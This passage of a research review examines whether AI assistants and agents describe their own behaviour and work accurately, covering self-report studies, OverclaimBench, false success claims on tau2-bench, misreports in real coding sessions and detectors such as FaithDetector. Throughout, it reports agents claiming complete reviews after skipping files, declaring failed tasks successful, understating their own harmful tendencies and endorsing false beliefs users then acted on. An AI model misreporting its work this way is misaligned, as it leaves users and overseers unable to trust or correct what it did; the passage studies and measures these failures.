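A study of a mental-health chatbot shows a more thorough way to check a classifier, although this classifier detected crises rather than dependence. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the chatbot's developer, had clinicians review all 76 sessions that the software had flagged out of 7,493. The clinicians confirmed every one. They also searched a random 1,200 sessions for missed crises and found none. That result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.25%, or about 18 missed crises in the unflagged sessions.

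### Where auditors and users see different things

Auditors can cover far more conversations than surveys can. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, while about 4,000 people answered their survey. Auditors also don't need users to volunteer an opinion, but the privacy protections in such studies make individual verdicts harder to check.

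Auditors can also benefit from being outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found users who adopted conspiracy theories endorsed by Claude and acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended, so asking them whether Claude had misled them would have revealed little.

An auditor who can work out the right answer may catch errors that a satisfied user misses. In a set of maths-tutoring conversations in GAUGE, 31 received human ratings of at least 8 out of 10, but the tutoring was incorrect in 12 of those 31. In one of the 12, the problem was how many passes 11 players make in total if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly calculated that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330. The human rating for this conversation was 10 out of 10, while an LLM judge gave it 1 out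 of 7.

Auditors may apply different standards from users. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 study, GPT-4o rated the assistant's suggestions highly actionable, meaning that they offered concrete steps, in 96% of the human users' conversations. The users gave full marks for practicality in only 59% of the same conversations. A plan with clear steps can still be useless to someone who lacks the money or time to follow it.

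The validation of GPT-4o's ratings would not have revealed this gap. Human checkers agreed with 94% of its actionability labels in a sample of 100 conversations, but if they, like GPT-4o, gave the top label about 96% of the time, chance alone would produce 92% agreement. They also checked whether GPT-4o had applied the definition correctly, not whether the plan suited the user.

Auditors usually can't see what happens after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and regretted it almost at once, but they could identify these cases only because the users returned to the chat and said so. They found evidence that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, and they think both figures are probably underestimates. Asking a random sample of users a week later what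 they did with the advice and how it turned out would give a better estimate, though it would still miss people who hadn't discovered the error.

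## Do models describe their own behaviour accurately?

Auditors can judge only past conversations, but someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a database wants to know how it will behave next. The easiest way to find out is to ask it. If the agent says it tends to be cautious but isn't, a user who gives it more freedom because of that answer is over-relying on it. Researchers test such answers by comparing them with the model's behaviour on many occasions.

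### A questionnaire for 25 models

Earlier studies gave language models personality tests written for people and found that the answers predicted little about the models' behaviour. The tests may have been at fault, since human traits may not describe how chatbots differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 items about what language models do. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for" from 1 to 5. The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

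Contreras tested 25 models from 17 developers on 240 statements about their own behaviour, putting each statement to each model 30 times, always in a new conversation. Grouping the statements that models answered in similar ways produced five scales, based on 100 of the statements: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusals), boldness (originality and strong opinions) and verbosity (unrequested disclaimers, introductions and offers). The models' self-descriptions were very stable, with scores from the first 15 rounds correlating with scores from the last 15 at 0.965 or higher on every scale.

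To observe behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies on the same five scales. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Reliability of people's ratings | Highest correlation with people that could be seen |
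|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | – | – |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models differ in ways outsiders can see. But the models' own descriptions hardly matched those differences. Their average correlation with people's ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it far more guarded than average.

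### The noise ceiling

A low correlation can also come from noisy ratings. Each model's average rating contains some error, because it is based on only a few dozen ratings from people who partly disagree. Even if the models' self-reports matched their true verbosity perfectly, the correlation between self-reports and ratings would therefore be below 1. The highest correlation that could be expected given this error is called the noise ceiling.

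To estimate the ceiling, Contreras split each model's ratings at random into two halves, correlated the halves across the 25 models and adjusted for each half containing fewer ratings than the whole. For verbosity, this gave a reliability of 0.31, meaning that about 31% of the variation in the models' average ratings reflects real differences and the rest is noise. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, provided the self-reports are themselves almost free of noise, as they were here:

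noise ceiling ≈ √0.31 ≈ 0.56

The correlation for verbosity was 0.40, about 71% of 0.56. Verbosity is therefore a partial exception to the general failure, but a shaky one, because the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. Self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Models may have some idea of how much unrequested material they add without knowing how long their answers are.

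Models' self-reports of guardedness correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings, and noise doesn't explain this result. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, so a correlation of up to 0.78 was possible. The choice of requests may explain part of the low correlation. Only four of the 20 were chosen to bring out caution, and a request for restaurant recommendations gives a model little reason to refuse. On those four, the correlation was 0.35 (−0.05 to 0.62). Contreras treats this explanation as a hypothesis for later studies, because each model received only six to nine ratings on those requests. With so few requests chosen to bring out caution, the −0.14 is weaker evidence about how well models describe their caution in risky situations than it appears.

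The models' self-reports also depended on the form of the question, so a developer could get a different picture of the same model by changing the format. Contreras compared the models' answers to the statements with their answers to the 60 situations. Both covered the same tendencies, but the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07).

On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Some of the gap could be noise, because the judges rated every reply and people rated 300. But correcting for noise in people's ratings raises the 0.18 only to 0.26. The replies' length, formatting and use of exclamation marks didn't explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that models and judges may have learned the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The evidence for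 this is only suggestive, since the difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.042) and would not have been significant after correcting for the five scales tested. Still, a company that had checked this scale only against LLM judges would have concluded that its models described themselves well.

### The same question about AI in general

Contreras compared models with one another. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model can identify the situations in which it is more likely to misbehave. They used nine behavioural evaluations and nine models. Three of the models appear both with and without a reasoning step before the answer, which makes twelve model entries.

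In one evaluation, a model answers multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects, and a user then insists that a different answer is correct. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave up a correct answer in each subject, and asked it to predict those rates. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, so a model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives way more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which scores zero because identical predictions don't rank the subjects. The other evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure, discriminating between applicants and breaking an airline's booking rules.

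A model could score well without self-knowledge. Suppose all models give in more often on philosophy than on arithmetic. A model trained on text about AI assistants could correctly predict this pattern for itself without knowing anything about its own behaviour in particular. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also asked each model about "capable AI agents in general", and tested how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour.

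| What the model was given | Question about itself | Question about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The models' self-reports were almost useless when the models had only a description. Seeing the exact test questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself (0.28 versus 0.24). That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval limits any advantage of asking about the model itself to at most 0.03. Any accuracy in the self-reports could therefore have come from general knowledge about AI assistants.

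The 0.35 figure needs careful interpretation because it averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their random errors. In a fairer comparison that took each model's answers separately, the answers correlated at 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

Some evaluations left little room for self-knowledge. Models largely agree on which school subjects are hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation in accuracy is specific to one model. For the airline agent, most of the measurable variation is model-specific. On the two airline evaluations, models' answers about themselves scored higher than their answers about AI agents in general (0.11 against −0.09, and 0.22 against 0.02). But each figure is based on only seven conditions per model, and other models' answers did about as well (0.24 and 0.21).

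When models were given the exact test questions, their predictions about themselves also added a little information beyond what other models' behaviour revealed (partial correlation 0.12, interval 0.05 to 0.20). Some of that could be self-knowledge, but a model could get the same result by reading the questions well. Larger models were not detectably better at reporting on themselves.

The average measured behaviour of the other models was by far the best predictor of a model's own behaviour, with a correlation of 0.53, and it did not require asking the model any questions.

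### Flattering answers

Models describe themselves more flatteringly than they describe AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that had only a description gave themselves rates 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they had the exact test questions. They also gave themselves higher rates of correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it needs confirmation. However, they had predicted before the tests that direct self-reports would understate harmful behaviour, and the self-reports were 19 points too low on average.

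The understatement was largest, at 42 points, in an evaluation that puts an agent under increasing pressure to use a forbidden tool. When asked about themselves, models nearly always denied that they would use it. When asked about AI agents in general and shown the test questions, the same models gave graded answers that correlated with their own behaviour at 0.43, compared with 0.06 for their answers about themselves. They evidently had information about which situations were risky but didn't use it when answering about themselves. Developers would therefore get a better forecast by asking what AI agents typically do, and a model's claim that it would never do something offers users little reassurance.

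### Habits on everyday tasks

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied more ordinary habits, such as whether an agent asks questions before it answers, after it answers, both or never. Eighteen models each carried out 86 everyday tasks three times with a simulated user, and an LLM judge labelled every run on 23 habits. Fourteen of the models then answered a multiple-choice question about each habit, ten times per question, to describe their typical behaviour.

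The option a model chose most often matched its most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The match rate varied by model, from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some mismatches may be the judge's mistakes, since its labels agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of the cases that had a majority.

Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat because models share many habits. The average similarity between two models' profiles was 0.80, where 1 means identical. A model that always named the usual habit of AI agents would probably do better than chance. Blandfort and Pawar's control, which asks each model about AI agents in general, would show how much of the 50.9% is specific to the model itself.

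### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict properties of their own replies to given prompts, such as the second character. Models that hadn't been trained for this task did no better than always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

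Binder and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did after training on examples of Llama's behaviour. The two should have been about equally accurate if the examples were their only source of information. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions changed to match. Binder and colleagues conclude that models have access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. The researchers did not get these results on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

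This experiment includes a strong control, but the comparison could still favour the first model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in what is easy for them to predict. A fairer comparison would use a model very similar to the first. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models were generally better at predicting similar models, but had no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

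Later versions of the test have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to judge claims about their own behaviour, but neither judged claims about itself better than the other model did after training on the same claims. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which models estimate the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, at which a sentence was produced. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models were no better at this for their own output than for that of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

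*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compared models' explanations of their own behaviour with explanations written by other models. A model's own explanations were consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. The other models came from different families, though, so the result doesn't rule out that a model from the same family would have explained the behaviour just as well.

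Even a model with a real advantage on Binder and colleagues' test may know little about its own tendencies. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could succeed by internally simulating its reply to the prompt. That would let it predict the second character of one reply, but not how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations.

Blandfort and Pawar tested this distinction by repeating the training with four models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of single replies rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported tendencies and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

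### Training changes the behaviour

A developer could try to correct a model's self-descriptions by training it on measurements of its behaviour, but training also changes behaviour. For example, a developer might train a model to report that it gives up 40% of its right answers when users object. If the training also reduces the true rate to 25%, the model's report will be wrong. The developer would have to measure and retrain the model again, and the new report would be more accurate only if the behaviour changed less the second time.

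Blandfort and Pawar found that, on a scale measuring how readily models agree with statements, training moved Llama 3.3 70B by 0.27 on average and Gemma 4 31B by only 0.05.

Training can also make a model's self-reports match its behaviour better without an equal gain in self-knowledge. In the discrimination evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But training also made Llama's behaviour more typical, which raised its correlation with other models' average behaviour by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 can count as a gain in self-knowledge. All four models had such a gain on that evaluation, between 0.07 and 0.29, but Blandfort and Pawar found no consistent improvement on the other evaluations.

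### Habits that researchers trained in

Models do better at describing narrow habits that researchers have trained into them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and that the models could then describe the habit in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". A model would be unlikely to say this from general knowledge about AI assistants. To pass Blandfort and Pawar's control, it would also have to give a different answer about AI agents in general, since training on insecure code might make it pessimistic about all code.

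An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues comes closest to meeting the controls. They trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, much as a house buyer might care twice as much about location as about size. The models then reported those weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have worked them out from general knowledge of AI or from another model's habits. Singh and colleagues credit the experiment with strong controls against inferring the answer from the question. The models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their own processing, but the difference matters little to a user who wants a correct answer.

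These results don't contradict Blandfort and Pawar's, because they concern a different kind of habit. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights could produce both a trained habit and the ability to describe it. A single direction in the model's internal activity captured most of the effect, and the directions differed between tasks. A habit stored so compactly may be easy to report. How often a model gives in to users depends on many situations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest, but haven't tested, that no single computation contains that rate for the model to report.

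They also cite five studies in which models' stated preferences or values predicted their behaviour in particular settings, but object that this work lacks a baseline that predicts behaviour without consulting the model. Consistent stated preferences don't show that a model describes its behaviour accurately either. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings based on some of the stated choices of seven models predicted their other stated choices with 94.4% accuracy. This compares the models' answers with each other, much like the stable questionnaire scores in Contreras's study.

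Blandfort and Pawar suggest that an agent could describe itself accurately by looking up a record of its past behaviour. An agent with access to its logs could count how often it ran the tests in its last hundred tasks. But a separate model could use the record instead. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured rates from other situations, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their behaviour, while those of a separate model given the same figures had a correlation of 0.28.

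## Do agents' reports match the work they did?

A claim about one finished job is easier to check than a claim about habits, because a log or a test can often show whether it is true. Suppose a developer asks an agent to review 50 files for security problems before a release. The agent opens 35 of them, repairs the login page and reports back. Its report could mislead the developer in three ways.

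| Kind of misreport | What the agent might write | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about actions | "I read all 50 files." | Count the files opened in the execution record |
| False claim of success | "The login page is now secure." | Test the login page or inspect its final state |
| Undisclosed gap | A list of problems, with no mention of the 15 unread files | Compare the request with the record, then search the report for any mention of the difference |

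A report can misstate what the agent did, misstate whether it worked, or fail to mention work left undone, and each problem can occur without the others. An agent could describe every edit accurately and still be wrong that the edits worked. It could also claim to have run tests it never ran on code that happens to work, and testing the code would not reveal that the claim was false. A report that leaves out unfinished work may contain no false statements, so whoever checks it also has to know what the user asked for.

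### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review tasks. The tasks were to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vet mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review an infrastructure configuration and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship. The researchers planted between one and four defects in each set of files. Every set fitted into the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can handle at once), so an agent could read all of it. The researchers put no pressure on the agents in the prompts and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

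Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. A script counted a file as touched if the tool results of the agent or its subagents contained at least one line found only in that file. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files.

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). In 409 of these they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they didn't disclose the gap. Together, these misleading reports make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs. In the remaining 152 incomplete reviews, the agent admitted it had not covered everything. The table shows five of the models, each with 100 runs, and the total for all twelve.

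| Model | Left a file unread | Claimed a complete review | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 | 65.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 | 96.2% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 | 80.4% |

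Counting only explicit false claims would have changed the ranking. Grok-4.6 made them in 10% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model, but in another 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Opus 5 made explicit false claims slightly more often than average, yet it misled least often overall because it never just omitted that a review was incomplete.

The file count is lenient, since reading one line of a file is enough for it to count. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines. An agent that skimmed every file but claimed to have read them in full does not count as overclaiming, so the true number of false claims about reading is probably higher. The division between false claims and silence is less certain than the file count, because it depends on how the LLM judge interprets loose wording such as "I reviewed the repository".

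Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the planted defects, compared with 58.2% for those that falsely claimed a complete review and 42.0% for those that left a gap without mentioning it. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but they had warned the reader. Most of these misses came from not reading the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tool results, and 1.8% when they had not. The researchers pooled tasks that differed in difficulty. Admissions were more common in the proof review, for example, where the defects were hard to spot. The gap between 58.2% and 32.4% may therefore partly reflect which tasks led to overclaiming.

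### Does delegating the reading help?

Some agents divide a job among subagents, other model instances that each do a part and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest. Requiring subagents increased the share of reviews that touched every file, although the increase was not statistically significant for GPT-5.6-terra.

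With subagents, some reviews were still incomplete, and the share of these that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed at or near 100% for the GPT models. It ranged from 83% to 100% across the six models. A main agent may not know what its subagents skipped, but it could still say that it had not checked their work.

A user may still receive fewer misleading reports when agents delegate, because fewer reviews are incomplete. For example, if delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 70 in 100 to 40, but raised the share of those with misleading reports from 70% to 90%, misleading reports would fall from 49 to 36. Smyth and colleagues found that explicit false claims became less common overall when they required subagents.

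OverclaimBench has only five tasks, which the researchers designed to elicit overclaiming. They chose large, nested collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce it. The 67.9% and 80.4% figures therefore describe demanding reviews and can't be applied to agents' work in general. Comparisons between models also need care. The researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Also, each proprietary model ran in its own developer's software, while the open-weight models all ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

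### Claims of success on failed tasks

OverclaimBench measures whether agents did the reading they reported, regardless of how good the result was. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies false claims of success in runs from τ²-bench, the customer-service test on which GAUGE is based. In one example, an airline agent reported a $686 refund that did not appear in the database.

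A program checked the final state of 9,876 runs by eight models and found that 1,730 had failed. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". A false claim of success ended 616 of them (35.6%), while 753 ended with an admission of failure, a question or a transfer to a human. The other 361 were ambiguous. People who read 200 of the messages agreed with the automatic labels in 91.5% of cases.

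The share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. In several of its runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The share also varied by setting, from just under half for airline and retail tasks to 3% for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Those checks may have exposed errors before the agent closed the conversation, but with only one such setting, Advani could not rule out other explanations.

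The share was even higher, at 75.8%, on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. But the models were older, such as GPT-4o, and the figure covers only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. Two other designs reported success every time they finished.

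These percentages are all shares of failed tasks, but a user deciding whether to check a report needs to know what share of success reports are false. If every successful τ²-bench run ended with a claim of success, there would be 616 false claims and 8,146 true ones, so about 7% of success reports would be false. An agent can therefore misreport over a third of its failures and still be right in most of its success reports, which gives users little reason to start checking.

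An agent may also give a false report because it misjudged its work. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot and had to judge from camera images and sensor readings whether they had completed a task. A hidden program checked the outcome. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one set of supporting software and 11 of 41 with another.

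Many of the failed attempts reached a time or tool-call limit before the agent had stated a result. Of the remaining failed attempts, Astra made false claims in 18% (3 of 17) and Opus 5 in 48% in both setups (13 of 27 and 11 of 23). These rates are rough because there were so few attempts. They also measure something different from the rates in OverclaimBench, where the agent's own tool results showed which files it had read. If a robot agent can't see that an object is slightly out of place, it has made an error of perception, though its user still receives a false report.

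### Reports in real coding sessions

Benchmarks can show that agents misreport their work, but not how often users receive such reports. The best evidence on this comes from Yang and colleagues, who sampled coding sessions at random and took one work report from each. They compared the claims in 435 reports with the preceding conversation and tool records. In 162 reports (37.24%), the records contradicted or did not fully support at least one claim. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

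The figure gives a wrong number the same weight as a fix that never reached the live system, so it doesn't measure the share of reports that would have harmed someone. Some unsupported claims may also be true. But the researchers could not settle some claims and may have missed others, so the actual figure could be higher. The sessions came from developers who chose to share their logs in public repositories, and results may differ for commercial projects.

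Yang and colleagues separately collected claims that users had challenged and classified 339 of them to find out what kinds of claims go wrong. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after 225 tests had passed, but it had sent the changes to the wrong repository |
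| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent said that its fix was in a set of changes that the project had accepted an hour before the fix existed |

Many of these reports described real work. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. A reviewer who used the log only to confirm that the test had run and passed would have accepted the report. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test and said that it had not yet checked startup in the real program.

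The researchers also followed what happened after users challenged a claim. Dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three). Recorded agent time averaged 12.71 minutes, but the median was 5.57, so a few long cases raised the average considerably. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of the 849 messages from these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of 849 messages from other sessions. The first figure falls to 30.71% if the first objections are left out. The researchers did not match the comparison messages for how well the work was going, so part of the gap probably reflects annoyance with the broken software itself.

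Cases found through complaints omit errors that nobody noticed, and users may notice a faulty explanation less often than a failed repair. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this problem because the researchers read them whether or not a user had complained.

### Can software find the false claims?

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each one with the earlier record. They tested it on 2,356 claims from the random sample. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. When asked only to find unfaithful claims in the report, the same model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its alarms were correct. The detector's macro-F1, which combines these two measures for both faithful and unfaithful claims,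 was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request.

These figures imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. They measure the detector's agreement with the researchers' annotations, which might share some of its mistakes. The researchers and the detector both relied only on the record, so a claim could be faithful to the record and still be false.

LLM judges did much worse in Advani's tests. Five models read τ²-bench conversations and tried to tell false successes from real ones. None exceeded an AUC of 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, even with the full task specification. Advani found that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. They rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes.

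A simple program that learned which word patterns go with false success reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. If a company reviewed the 10% of conversations that the program scored as most suspicious, it would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best LLM judge. Half of the reviewed conversations would be false alarms. The program's AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70, depending on the method, when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse.

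FaithDetector and Advani's judges are hard to compare. FaithDetector used a newer model and checked individual claims against the record, while Advani's judges gave one verdict on a whole task, which had to match the final state of a database. The two studies suggest asking a model whether the record supports each claim, and testing the final state directly where possible.

Comparing a report with the record can also fail when the record is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that used a search tool limited to 20 results on an archive containing 4,772 matching documents. If the tool's output doesn't mention the limit, the agent may report that it found everything, and a verifier comparing the report with the output will agree. In an experiment with 1,200 runs, adding the missing information to the tool's output reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage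 points. In a separate test, three verifiers each judged 30 unsupported answers. They accepted them all with the original output and rejected them all with the revised output. The revised output also contained instructions on how to behave, so the experiment doesn't show how much the added information contributed by itself.

### What users complain about

Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns. Of these, 22.58%, or about 3,640, involved inaccurate self-reporting. It was the third most common problem, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the self-reporting cases, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. For example, it reported that it had met a requirement when it hadn't.

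Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user message fell, but the share involving inaccurate self-reporting rose. Other problems may have declined faster, so false reports didn't necessarily become more frequent. Some of the rise may also reflect a change in the tools people used. Self-reporting problems made up 26.66% of breakdowns in command-line tools and 20.36% in code editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from later months. Within each type of tool, the upward trend was not statistically significant.

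In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents handling tasks in ways users did not expect. The model found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. In 10.3% of them, the agent had misrepresented what it did. One user wrote that an agent claimed to have updated 15 files but had left one unchanged.

The Reddit posts show what kinds of problems exist but are weak evidence of how common each one is. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, how often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many respondents had experienced it (correlation 0.03). The respondents' memories were also a poor guide. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one, and nobody mentioned excessive flattery. But when the researchers later described excessive flattery to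 16 of them, 13 said they had experienced it.

Respondents considered the more severe kinds of failure harder to notice (correlation −0.61 across 23 categories). They rated misrepresented actions as both severe and hard to notice. These ratings are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per category, not measurements of how often users catch false reports. If these opinions are right, complaints will under-represent some of the most severe failures. After an agent misrepresented its work, respondents often planned to check its output by hand. One respondent, whose agent had gone beyond its task, made a habit of reviewing the actual changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

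### What developers disclose

Developers have begun to cover agents' false reports in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

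The meaning of such a score, like that of an over-reliance rate, depends on its denominator. OverclaimBench's 409 explicit false claims are 35.9% of all runs but 52.8% of incomplete ones. A model that finished more of its reviews could lower the first figure without becoming more honest about those it didn't finish. A score could also improve if agents stopped making false claims but left the gaps in their work unmentioned, unless the developer counts undisclosed gaps too.

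OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to training that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The training evidently did not solve the problem for long file reviews, though it may have helped, since there was no version without it for comparison.

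### From false reports to over-reliance

A false report leads to over-reliance only if the user accepts it. Suppose an agent fails at 40 tasks and reports 30 of them as successes. The user accepts 27 of these reports and catches the other three. The overclaim rate is 30/40, or 75%, and the acceptance rate is 27/30, or 90%. Over-reliance, as a share of failed tasks, is their product:

over-reliance = overclaim rate × acceptance rate = 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, or 67.5%

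Counting directly gives the same result, since 27 of 40 is 67.5%. The calculation assumes that the user doesn't treat the ten admitted failures as finished work. If the agent didn't mention some failures and the user assumed that those tasks were finished, they would have to be included too.

Over-reliance can fall because the agent makes fewer false reports or because the user accepts fewer of them. If the agent reported only 10 of the 40 failures as successes and the user still accepted 90% of those reports, over-reliance would fall to 22.5%. If the agent's reports stayed the same but the user accepted only half of the false ones, it would fall to 37.5%. However, users may check less carefully once false reports become rare, which would cancel part of the benefit of a more honest agent.

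The acceptance rate must be calculated from false reports alone, because a rate for all reports would also count the true ones. Suppose the agent made 30 false reports and also completed 160 tasks that it reported correctly. A user who rejected only three of the false reports would have accepted 187 of 190 reports, or 98%, but 27 of the 30 false ones, or 90%.

OverclaimBench found misleading reports in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, but it had no users, so how often people would accept those reports is unknown. Even if users accepted every one, misleading reports could cause over-reliance in at most 80.4% of incomplete reviews on those tasks. People accepted 80% of wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, but a developer reading a report on their own project has different knowledge, stakes and ways of checking. There is therefore no good reason to believe the estimate of about 64%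 that comes from multiplying the two rates.

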